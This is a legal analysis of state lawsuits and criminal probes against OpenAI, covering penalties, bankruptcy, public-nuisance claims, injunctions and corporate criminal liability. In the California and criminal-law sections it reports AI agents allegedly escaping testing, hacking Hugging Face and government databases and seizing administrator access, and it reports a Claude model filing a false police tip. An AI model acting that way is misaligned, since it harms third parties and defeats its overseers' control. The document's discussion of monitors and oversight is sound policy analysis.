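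More states sued after October 14. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in state court on October 23, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). In November, California filed its suit over the Hugging Face break-in.

### Why the suits usually stay in state court

When a state sues a company in state court, the company often tries to move the case to federal court. It can generally do so only if the case could have started there. A company can meet this test if the state sues under federal law, so attorneys general base their claims on state law alone. A company can also move many cases between citizens of different states, but a state does not count as a citizen of any state under this rule.

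In *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected another argument for moving these cases to federal court. The defendants claimed that Mississippi's case was a "mass action" because the state was really suing for many individual consumers. The Court held that the case was not a mass action because the state was the only plaintiff.

A company can still try to show that a state claim depends on an important dispute about federal law, for example, if a state called a practice unfair only because it broke federal children's privacy rules. OpenAI fought to keep Florida's suit from a state jury (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*), but by mid-September a federal judge had sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That ruling does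 not bind other federal judges, but it is a bad sign for OpenAI if it tries the same approach elsewhere.

The attorneys general want to be in state court partly because of the juries. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, said he wanted Nebraska parents on the jury that decided how OpenAI had harmed the state, Opsahl reported. But not every consumer case goes to a jury. The Iowa Attorney General's *Petition* (2026) against General Motors is an equity case, and in Iowa a judge normally decides those.

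Separate suits also give the states several chances to win. If an Arkansas judge throws out that state's case, Kansas can continue with its own, although the Kansas judge may find the Arkansas ruling persuasive. OpenAI has to defend itself under different statutes and could face differing orders. It therefore has a strong reason to settle with many states at once, as Meta did in August for $18 billion over children's safety on social media.

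Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach cited congressional inaction as another reason for suing now, saying that members of Congress had introduced more than 150 AI bills and that most had not received a committee vote. He can sue under existing state consumer protection law without waiting for Congress. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) quotes him as saying that attorneys general "have the power to move quickly." They can file quickly, but a contested case may still take years to reach a judgment.

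### How courts calculate civil penalties

State laws usually set a maximum civil penalty for each violation, so the total depends heavily on what counts as one violation. Arkansas is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, plus another $10,000 for each one that harmed an older or disabled person.

Suppose OpenAI made 20 misleading statements about ChatGPT's safety and 100,000 people in Arkansas used the product. If each statement counts as one violation, the basic maximum penalty is 20 × $10,000, or $200,000. If each user counts as one violation, it is 100,000 × $10,000, or $1 billion.

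Either method could produce the wrong penalty. A company could show one false advertisement to millions of people, so counting it as one violation may make the penalty too small to matter. But some users may never have seen any of OpenAI's safety claims, so counting every user may punish the company for deceiving people it did not reach. A court could instead count the people who saw each statement, if the state had records good enough to identify them.

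An earlier Arkansas case shows how much a penalty can depend on how violations are counted. In 2012 a state judge ordered a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary to pay about $1.2 billion over its marketing of the antipsychotic drug Risperdal. Nearly all of that came from counting 238,874 prescriptions as separate violations of a Medicaid fraud law, at $5,000 each. Another $11.4 million or so came under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which Arkansas now uses against OpenAI. The judge counted 4,569 copies of a misleading letter to doctors as separate violations of that act, at $2,500 each. If he had treated the letter as a single violation, the penalty under that act would have been $2,500.

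The Arkansas Supreme Court threw out the whole award in 2014. It held that the Medicaid law did not apply and that the trial judge had wrongly let the jury see some evidence. It did not decide how to count violations in a case like the one against OpenAI.

In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The trial judge had charged $1,250 for each misleading communication. The appeals court removed another $42 million or so for conversations between sales staff and doctors, because the state had not proved what was said in them. A state suing over what ChatGPT told people might find this easier to prove, since OpenAI keeps records of many conversations.

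Some legislatures have partly settled how to count violations. Iowa allows up to $40,000 per violation, four times the basic maximum in Arkansas, but its courts can't treat the same conduct as several violations merely because the company repeated it to more than one person. If OpenAI made 20 distinct misleading statements, Iowa's maximum would be $800,000 however many Iowans used ChatGPT. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to refund customers or change the product could matter far more than that penalty.

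These figures are maximums, and judges can impose much less. They commonly consider how serious the harm was, whether the company acted in bad faith and how much it can afford. This uncertainty encourages both sides to settle, because OpenAI cannot easily rule out a very large penalty and a state cannot count on winning one.

### The Character.AI cases and bankruptcy

A state that wins a penalty may be unable to collect it if the developer runs out of money. States have faced this problem with Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to chatbots playing fictional characters. In December 2024, Texas began investigating its owner, Character Technologies, and 14 other companies over children's privacy and safety. In August 2025, Texas demanded information about whether Character.AI had misleadingly presented its chatbots as mental health tools. Kentucky sued the company in January 2026,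 accusing it of misleading families about the dangers to children. Forty attorneys general later filed in the company's bankruptcy case.

Bankruptcy automatically stops most lawsuits against a company so that creditors don't rush to take what is left. Congress made an exception for governments enforcing laws that protect the public, so a state can usually continue a consumer protection case, win an injunction and have the court decide how much the company owes. But the state cannot seize the company's money to collect that amount. It has to file a claim with the bankruptcy court and wait with the other creditors.

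A state may not collect much from a bankrupt developer. Lenders with rights over particular assets are paid first, and in a liquidation, penalties meant to punish the company are generally paid after ordinary debts. Refunds for consumers can rank higher than penalties, so a state may recover more by seeking the money people lost. If the company reorganizes and stays in business, it can usually cancel many old debts, but some debts it owes to a government because of fraud survive. A state with a deception claim could argue that its claim is among them.

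When a bankrupt company is sold, the judge can often let the buyer take its assets free of most old claims. A chatbot company's assets may include its models and records of users' private conversations. An injunction against the old company may not clearly bind the buyer, who could start offering the same chatbot to children again.

States can ask a bankruptcy judge to block the sale of a company's customer data or attach conditions to it. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to stop it from selling customers' genetic data without their consent. The judge approved a sale to a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, which promised to keep existing privacy protections and let customers delete their data. If an AI developer went bankrupt, attorneys general could ask for similar limits on how the buyer handles users' old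 conversations, and for age checks on any chatbot it keeps running.

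## Can a state court order a company to stop developing AI models?

The eight October suits mostly concern what OpenAI tells its customers and how ChatGPT interacts with them. California and Florida have also asked state judges to control how the company builds and tests its models. A judge could probably order OpenAI to test dangerous models more safely, but an order to halt development would be much harder to justify. Florida has come closest to asking for a halt, since it wants OpenAI to stop building new models unless outsiders approve its safeguards.

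### California's suit over unsafe testing

Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco on November 16. He relies partly on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He also claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. A court can order whoever is responsible for a public nuisance to end it.

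OpenAI tests some models without their usual safeguards, so outsiders depend on the company to isolate and monitor those models. Bonta alleges that it did neither properly. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), he says OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring called for by its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities in its models. Bonta also alleges that around 1,200 agents took part in a message board and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

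The California Attorney General also describes attacks on databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. He says OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems and gained administrator access. Proving these attacks would help him get an injunction, because a judge has more reason to order changes when a problem keeps happening.

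The most damaging part of the complaint may be OpenAI's alleged admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of these incidents involved access to information that could identify people. Bonta's office says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (Radar Digital, 2026). The total does not show how serious the incidents were, because losing control could mean anything from an agent briefly opening a forbidden website to an attack lasting days.

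Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30 and says the company "failed to substantially comply." Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta specifically accuses OpenAI of withholding details about the full set of incidents. Bonta could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena. Now that he has sued, he can demand the same records in the lawsuit, along with sworn testimony from OpenAI's staff.

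He wants an injunction, an order to end the alleged nuisance, and disgorgement, which means giving up money gained through wrongdoing. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), though other ways of counting could produce a much larger total. By comparison, ChatGPT was bringing in about $2 billion a month by this spring, according to News From The States.

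OpenAI has objected that Bonta singled it out. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also said the company took "misalignment" seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. On the day of the suit, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release, Mills reported. Like the August changes to ChatGPT, this monitoring helps OpenAI argue against an injunction more than against penalties for earlier conduct.

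A group of nonprofits is seeking an injunction against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. Private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law only if the alleged practice cost them money or property. An organization can sometimes meet this requirement by showing that it diverted staff time to deal with the practice. Bonta doesn't need to show any such loss, so he can more easily get a ruling on OpenAI's testing.

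### Is risky testing a public nuisance?

Under California law, a nuisance includes anything that harms health or interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. Courts also require the interference to be substantial and unreasonable, and the state must show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing it.

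Causation should be the easiest part for California to prove. OpenAI chose the models, removed the safeguards and ran the tests. Those decisions gave the agents the opportunity to attack, even if OpenAI blames the agents for choosing to do so.

Bonta will have a harder time showing that the testing interfered with a public right. A break-in at one company violates that company's rights, much as a burglary does. Bonta argues that the danger extends to everyone who relies on computers connected to the internet, and that they should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. Courts have long treated storing explosives in a city as a public nuisance, even if nothing has exploded, because it endangers the public. The analogy helps Bonta, but a judge can predict what explosives will do much more easily than what an AI agent will do.

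OpenAI can also argue that the harm so far is not substantial. By its own account, the agents obtained only a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data. Bonta warns that rogue agents could interfere with power grids and hospital systems, but he has not said that OpenAI's agents have done so. A court can stop a threatened nuisance before anyone gets hurt, but usually requires proof that serious harm is very likely. The number of past escapes would help Bonta prove this, especially if internal records show that some of them nearly caused serious damage.

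A court decides whether the interference was unreasonable by weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct. Testing a model's hacking abilities has social value because a developer needs to know what criminals could do with the model if they got around its safeguards. But a developer can learn most of this on computers with no route to the internet. Bonta's case is therefore much stronger if he accepts that OpenAI may run such tests and challenges only how it ran them.

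Bonta's best precedent is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a California appeals court upheld a public nuisance ruling against three companies over lead paint. The companies or their predecessors had promoted the paint for use inside homes even though they knew it could poison children. The companies argued that a hazard inside private homes did not interfere with any public right. The court disagreed, comparing housing to water and electricity as a resource the whole community needs. Bonta could argue that computer networks are also such a resource.

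*ConAgra* also shows that a court will limit a remedy to what the evidence supports. The trial judge had ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to remove lead paint from homes built before 1981. The appeals court found too little evidence that the companies' promotion had put lead paint in homes built after 1950, so it told the judge to exclude those homes, which cut the fund to about $400 million. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. But lead paint was already on the walls of many homes, while Bonta mainly wants to prevent future attacks.

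In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar theory and threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioid painkillers. The court said that making and selling a lawful product rarely violates a public right. It added that Johnson & Johnson had no control over its drugs after selling them, and worried that manufacturers could be liable forever for how people used their products. The court also thought that legislators should deal with a policy problem as large as opioid addiction.

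The Oklahoma ruling does not bind courts in other states, and much of its reasoning does not fit California's suit. OpenAI was itself running the agents that attacked Hugging Face and had not sold them, so the case is more like one against a factory that leaks poison than one against a company that sells painkillers. The court's point about policy is a bigger problem for Bonta, because a judge would have to decide how much risk the public should accept for AI research. A judge could partly avoid that question by ruling only on precautions that OpenAI had promised to take or could have taken cheaply.

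Florida's public nuisance claim is closer to the opioid case. It covers the marketing, sale and distribution of ChatGPT, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. But OpenAI has far more control over ChatGPT than a drug company has over pills it has sold, because ChatGPT runs on computers OpenAI controls and the company can change it at any time.

Florida also has its own unhelpful precedent. In 2001, a state appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's suit to make gun manufacturers redesign their products. The court called the suit an attempt to regulate guns "through the medium of the judiciary" and said that the power to regulate them belonged to the legislature. Florida could respond that a county has less authority than the state's attorney general, but OpenAI would probably still cite the case against any order to redesign its models.

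### Florida's request to halt new models

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1. His office relies mainly on the state's law against deceptive and unfair practices and wants to hold Altman personally liable. To do so, it would generally have to show that Altman took part in the deception, or that he knew about it and had the power to stop it. Florida also seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*.

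On September 28, about two weeks after a federal judge returned the case to state court, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case is pending. He wants OpenAI to stop developing new models unless it has "third-party approved safety guardrails," according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026).

His motion also covers ChatGPT itself. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Uthmeier wants the court to keep minors in Florida off the service and stop OpenAI from collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. He also wants it to ban misleading claims about ChatGPT's safety and accuracy, and design features that prolong conversations to keep users engaged. In the motion, he objects to ChatGPT's use of first-person language as well. The court does not appear to have ruled as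 of early December.

A Florida judge can grant a temporary injunction if the state shows four things:

- It has a substantial likelihood of winning the case.
- It is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
- Other legal remedies, such as money, would not be adequate.
- The injunction would serve the public interest.

Judges often also compare the harm each side would suffer if the decision went against it. An injunction at this stage usually preserves the existing situation until trial, so a judge is likely to be more cautious about an order that makes a company change its business.

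**Likelihood of winning.** Florida has a reasonable chance of proving at least some of its deception claims, since a court can check specific promises about protections for teenagers. But those claims give a judge little reason to stop OpenAI from developing new models. A temporary injunction is supposed to protect the rights at issue in the case, and Uthmeier's original complaint, filed before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, is mainly about ChatGPT. Uthmeier now cites the break-in and other incidents involving agents, including an attack on the coding service RubyGems and attempts to hack US government websites. He may need to amend his complaint to make the safety of OpenAI's testing part of the case.

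**Irreparable harm** is harm that a court could not repair after a trial. Florida courts often presume it when the government is enforcing a law that protects the public, which should help Uthmeier with children's privacy and misleading advertising. The presumption helps less with new models, because he still has to connect their development to a violation of Florida law.

Delay can also count against a request for emergency relief. In July, a federal judge denied a request by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to block a Minnesota law immediately. The judge said that xAI's wait of nearly three months to sue suggested the harm was not immediate, Techdirt reported. Uthmeier waited almost four months after suing to ask for an injunction. His delay is easier to justify than xAI's, because much of his evidence about agents emerged during the summer and the case spent part of that time in federal court.

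**No adequate remedy.** Money would not undo the release of private health records or damage to a hospital's computers. A large attack could also cause more damage than OpenAI could pay for. Uthmeier has a strong argument if he can show that such an attack is likely. For misleading advertising, OpenAI could respond that refunds and penalties after a trial would be enough.

Uthmeier argues that OpenAI has already conceded that an injunction would serve the public interest. His motion calls it "a rare request for an injunction where the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed it," and says OpenAI asked the government to "tie them to the mast," a reference to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could not follow the Sirens' song. In a video, Uthmeier said Altman could join the request if he meant what he said about slowing down.

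OpenAI's conduct gives this argument some support. In August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). On September 25 it announced a pause in training its most capable models. Uthmeier filed his motion during the pause, which ended on October 1. A judge could conclude that a short halt would not ruin the company. The quick restart also shows that a voluntary pause may not be enough, since OpenAI can end one whenever it likes.

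But a company can support limits on the whole industry and oppose an order that binds only itself without contradiction. If OpenAI had to stop while its competitors continued, it could lose customers and researchers to companies that might be no more careful. The public would then gain much less safety than from a rule for everyone. Altman's statements are still useful to Florida, because a court can generally treat a chief executive's statements as evidence against the company. They could help prove that OpenAI understood the danger, but they are not consent to an injunction.

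The possible cost to OpenAI is another reason for caution. Someone who obtains a temporary injunction normally has to post a bond to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to have been wrongly granted. A Florida judge can excuse the state from posting one. OpenAI might then be unable to recover its losses from a months-long halt, even if it won at trial.

Uthmeier therefore has a much better chance of winning orders about children's data and advertising than an order against new models. A judge can grant part of a request and refuse the rest. The Constitution may also limit how far a Florida judge can control work that OpenAI does in California.

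### Can a judge write safety rules for AI?

An injunction could fail for being too vague, as the FTC's order against LabMD did. A judge can punish violations as contempt of court, so a company must be able to tell what the order requires. Florida's request does not seem to identify who would approve the guardrails or what standard they would use. The judge would also have to define what counts as a new model, because OpenAI often updates its existing models and would need to know which updates required approval.

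Judges can enforce a narrow order more easily than a broad one. In April, Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered OpenAI to keep one man's ChatGPT account locked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The man's former girlfriend had said he would use ChatGPT again to plan threats and violence. OpenAI had already suspended the account, and anyone with access to its records could check whether it stayed locked.

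A judge could also write fairly precise rules for testing. For example, an order could require OpenAI to run cyberattack tests only on computers with no internet connection, keep a person on duty who can shut a test down, and report every escape to the state within 24 hours. A judge could enforce these rules without understanding how a model works. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to build is much harder, and experts disagree about how to measure safety.

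Even if a judge could write such rules, OpenAI might argue that a regulator or the legislature should do it instead. California courts have sometimes refused to issue injunctions under the Unfair Competition Law that would require them to set complex policy for an industry or do a regulator's job. In 2007, for instance, an appeals court declined to decide whether a nursing home had enough nurses, partly because a state agency was better equipped to decide. No California agency has comparable day-to-day authority over AI testing, so OpenAI would have a weaker case for leaving the matter to a regulator, but it could still argue that the legislature should decide.

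A court can appoint a monitor, a technical expert who checks whether the company is obeying the order and reports to the judge. The Unfair Competition Law specifically lets judges appoint a receiver, who can take control of property or money for the court. In *ConAgra*, the appeals court told the trial judge to hold a hearing on who should be the receiver for the lead paint fund. Overseeing an AI developer would require different skills, and a monitor would need access to the company's test logs and staff.

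The federal antitrust case against Microsoft is a useful example. Under a settlement that a judge approved in 2002, three software experts monitored whether Microsoft was following rules meant to help other companies' software work with Windows. The government chose one expert, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid them and had to let them examine its source code and interview its employees. The oversight was due to last five years, but parts of it continued until 2011, largely because Microsoft took so long to produce accurate technical documents. The experts could find detailed problems that a judge would have missed, but they could not make the company fix them quickly. That delay would be more serious with AI, because a model can become outdated within months.

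The outside evaluators that OpenAI announced in November could do some of a monitor's work. But OpenAI selected them, agreed on the scope of their work, and can redact confidential information from what they publish. A court-appointed monitor could report problems directly to a judge, who could order the company to fix them. The same organization could serve as both evaluator and monitor, though a judge would want to know whether it depended on OpenAI for money or access.

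The Microsoft rules were a consent judgment, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce like any other court order. A consent judgment may be the most realistic way to get detailed safety rules for AI developers. OpenAI's engineers could help write requirements that work in practice, and the company could accept duties that a judge might hesitate to impose after a trial. The two sides could also agree on how to update the rules as the technology changes.

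The main risk is that the state will settle for promises that sound strict but change little. Bonta made a binding agreement with OpenAI in 2025, when he cleared its restructuring. It required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Hugging Face hack happened the next year. A consent judgment would be more likely to prevent another one if it covered models during training as well as before release, and gave an outside monitor the power to inspect tests unannounced.

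## Can a state prosecute an AI company for a crime?

A state can prosecute a company as well as a person, but for most crimes it must show that somebody at the company had criminal intent. That is hard to show if an AI model caused the harm and nobody at the company knew about it. California and Florida can win their civil suits against OpenAI without proving that anyone there committed a crime, but Florida is also investigating whether anyone did.

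### How a company can be guilty

A company can act only through people, so courts treat some of those people's crimes as the company's own. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal discounts that one of its managers arranged for sugar shippers. Federal courts now apply this rule to employees at any level, and some states do the same.

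Other states require more for serious crimes. In New York and Pennsylvania, for example, a company is generally guilty of a felony only if its board or a senior manager committed the crime, ordered it or recklessly tolerated it. Suppose an engineer noticed an AI agent breaking into another company's servers and let it continue because the test results were valuable. Under the broader rule, the engineer's crime could be enough to convict the AI company. A New York prosecutor seeking a felony conviction would usually have to show that the board or a senior manager took part in the crime or recklessly tolerated it.

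*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that the law treats an AI system as property, which has no duties and cannot be liable. A company therefore cannot inherit criminal intent from an AI agent as it would from an employee or manager.

Under an old rule, someone who commits a crime through an innocent person is guilty of it, as when a thief tricks a child into carrying goods out of a shop. A state could use the same reasoning to prosecute a hacker who tells an AI agent to rob a bank. But the rule requires the defendant to have intended the crime, so it does not help the state prosecute a developer whose agent robs a bank unprompted.

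A false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how this gap can protect a company. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted the tip to a police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In Pennsylvania, it is a crime to pretend to give the police information about an offense when you know you have none. If an Anthropic employee had written the tip, a prosecutor would have had a fairly simple case. But nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about it at the time, and the police complained that the company took two months to detect and report it. The tip did little damage because the police site had marked it as spam, but Anthropic would have had the same defense, that no employee knew about the tip, even if detectives had spent weeks on it.

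### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Investigators say the accused, Phoenix Ikner, used ChatGPT to plan the attack. He asked about guns, ammunition, and when and where he would find many people on campus, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026).

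Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI a year later, on April 21, 2026, on the theory that the company may have aided the shooting. In Florida, a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible for it as the person who carries it out, according to the Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face charges as "a principal in first-degree murder," according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. He later added the killings of two University of South Florida students to the investigation because the suspect had also consulted ChatGPT.

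Uthmeier's prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials covering users who threaten to hurt themselves or others, and when the company reports crimes to the police. They also demanded organization charts for three dates and a list of every employee who worked on ChatGPT. These records could show who was responsible for safety and what rules they had to follow. The records are less likely to show what those people knew, because the published list of demands does not include internal messages or any record of staff reviewing Ikner's conversations.

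OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the shooting. It says the chatbot gave factual answers available across the internet and did not encourage anything illegal. After the shooting, the company contacted the police to share information about the suspect's account, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Uthmeier acknowledged at the start of the investigation that he did not know whether OpenAI had committed a crime.

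In September, he said he was examining what executives knew about ChatGPT's behavior and what they intended by certain design choices. He expected to issue more subpoenas within about a week, according to FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026). As of early December, he does not appear to have charged OpenAI or any of its employees.

### Helping a user commit a crime

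Uthmeier's comparison between ChatGPT and a person leaves out criminal intent. To convict someone of murder for helping a killer, a Florida jury must find that the helper consciously intended the crime to happen. A shop clerk who tells a customer which ammunition fits a shotgun is not guilty of murder if the customer later shoots someone, but could be if the customer had explained his plan and the clerk wanted him to carry it out.

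Ikner's questions were much more alarming together than separately. He allegedly asked when the student union would be busiest and how many victims it takes to get media coverage, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026). A person who had read the whole conversation would have had good reason to call the police. But this helps a prosecutor only if someone at OpenAI did read it, and even then, that person's failure to stop the crime would not amount to intending it.

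Jill Schiefelbein, an AI strategist who teaches at the University of South Florida, compared OpenAI to a carmaker whose car a driver uses to kill someone. She is probably right that OpenAI did not intend the crime, but the comparison understates its control over ChatGPT. A carmaker does not answer drivers' questions about how to hurt people and usually cannot see what they are planning, whereas OpenAI can search conversations for signs of violence. Eugene Volokh, a free speech expert at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Central Florida Public Media that the result could be a kind of surveillance system that guesses which users might commit crimes. He also expects Uthmeier to struggle to prove criminal liability, and OpenAI could try to use Section 230 as a defense.

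Some states have lesser crimes with a lower standard. New York's criminal facilitation law covers a person who believes he is probably helping someone who intends to commit a crime, and whose help contributes to a felony. A New York prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting, but would have to prove that someone at the company believed one was probably coming.

### Recklessness and criminal negligence

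Prosecutors may have a better chance with crimes that do not require intent to cause harm. A person is reckless if he knows about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it. Criminal negligence usually means failing to notice such a risk when a reasonable person would have. The failure must be much worse than the ordinary carelessness that leads to a civil suit.

Legal experts consider these the most plausible charges against OpenAI, according to The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026), though many such crimes are only misdemeanors. In Florida, however, causing a death through "culpable negligence" is manslaughter, which can carry 15 years in prison. Culpable negligence means gross and flagrant conduct that the defendant knew, or reasonably should have known, was likely to cause death or serious injury.

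This approach would let Uthmeier focus on OpenAI's decisions rather than ChatGPT's answers. Suppose safety staff had warned managers that ChatGPT was helping people plan shootings, and the managers kept it running without a fix to avoid losing users. Their decision could be reckless even if they had never heard of Ikner. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that a convincing case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognized the risks but did not take them seriously enough.

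Florida would also have to prove that OpenAI caused the deaths. A gunman's choice to kill people can break the legal connection between someone else's earlier carelessness and the deaths. But in 2024, two Michigan juries convicted Jennifer and James Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their son killed four students at his high school. The parents had bought him a gun and did not take him home when the school showed them a violent drawing he had made that morning. A general warning that some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users are dangerous would be much weaker evidence than the specific warnings the Crumbleys had about their son.

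Prosecutors may prefer to charge whoever was closest to the harm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. A county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Another office charged the safety driver, who police said had been streaming a television show at the wheel. She pleaded guilty to endangerment. A developer that runs hundreds of AI agents at once may have no one in a comparable position.

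However, a local prosecutor can convict a very large company. In November 2018, a worn hook broke on a transmission tower owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility. This started the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise. Mike Ramsey, the district attorney of Butte County (population about 200,000), investigated with help from the state attorney general's office and presented the evidence to a grand jury. In June 2020, PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one count of unlawfully starting a fire.

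The penalty was tiny for a company of PG&E's size. PG&E paid the maximum fine, about $3.5 million, plus $500,000 for the cost of the investigation. The fine came to a little over $40,000 for each death. PG&E had taken in about $17 billion the year before, so the fine was less than two hours' revenue. Its civil settlement with fire victims was worth $13.5 billion. Ramsey did not charge any executives.

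Florida could have the same problem. Its basic maximum fine for manslaughter is $10,000, though a judge can instead impose up to twice what the offender gained or the victim lost. Federal criminal cases can cost companies far more. Purdue Pharma received more than $5 billion in criminal fines and penalties in April 2026 for its part in the opioid crisis, The Star reports.

A conviction can also put a company under a court's supervision. When the Camp Fire started, PG&E was on federal probation for crimes connected with a 2010 gas explosion that killed eight people. The judge used the probation to impose rules on tree trimming and inspections, but he called the company "a continuing menace to California" when the probation ended in 2022.

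PG&E's guilt depended on how people at the company had decided to inspect and maintain its old equipment, not on what a machine intended. A similar case against an AI developer would involve managers who put off fixing a known safety flaw. Convicting a developer would be much harder if its model did something that nobody at the company could reasonably have expected.

### State computer crime laws

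Charges based on recklessness fit the Hugging Face break-in less well, because these crimes mostly cover deaths, injuries and physical damage. California would more naturally use Section 502 of its Penal Code, the state's main hacking law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer, or causing it to be accessed, without permission. The ban on causing access suits AI agents well, since OpenAI started the test and ran the agents. But the prosecutor would have to prove that someone at OpenAI acted knowingly.

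In California, a person acts knowingly if he knows the relevant facts, even if he does not know that his conduct is illegal. An employee who saw the agents inside Hugging Face's servers, knew that Hugging Face had not agreed to it and deliberately kept them running could therefore be guilty. Section 502, like the federal hacking statute, is hard to apply to the days before anyone at OpenAI had connected its agents to the break-in. New York, where Hugging Face is based, also requires knowing conduct for its basic hacking crime.

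Under Section 502, knowingly accessing a computer and taking data without permission can be a felony punishable by up to three years in prison, but the usual maximum fine is $10,000. A company cannot go to prison, so unless the state also convicted an executive or employee, the main punishment might be damage to OpenAI's reputation.

### Florida's proposal to punish companies with "practical control"

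Uthmeier wants a new law that would make it easier to convict AI companies. In September, he proposed criminal penalties for any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product that takes part in a crime. The proposal targets companies with "practical control" over the product's design, training, deployment and safety settings, according to *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* (2026). A convicted company could have to pay large fines, compensate victims, accept a court-ordered monitor or suspend its business in Florida.

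Uthmeier's office had not yet drafted a bill for the proposal, according to *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (Perry, 2026). Florida legislators cannot consider one until March unless the state holds a special session. The Constitution forbids states from punishing earlier conduct under a new criminal law, so Florida could not use the proposed law against OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting.

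The "practical control" standard would make it easier to hold a developer criminally responsible for what its AI agent does. OpenAI has practical control over ChatGPT, so a prosecutor might not have to find an employee or manager who personally helped the gunman. The rest of the proposal may be too broad. A small business that puts another company's chatbot on its website could count as a distributor, even if it cannot change how the chatbot works.

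The Capitolist points out that the proposal does not yet settle what a company must know or intend. If a manager must know about the user's crime, the law would add little to Florida's existing rules on aiding. If the state does not have to prove any intent, a developer with excellent safeguards could be guilty because a user tricked its chatbot in a way nobody had foreseen. Legislators would need to state their choice clearly, because Florida's supreme court has been reluctant to assume that they meant to create a serious crime with no knowledge requirement.

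Defining when a chatbot has taken part in a crime is also hard, because many crimes depend on the offender's intent. Legislators could adopt Uthmeier's comparison and ask whether a person who gave the same answers would be guilty, but the result would depend on what they imagined that person knew and wanted.

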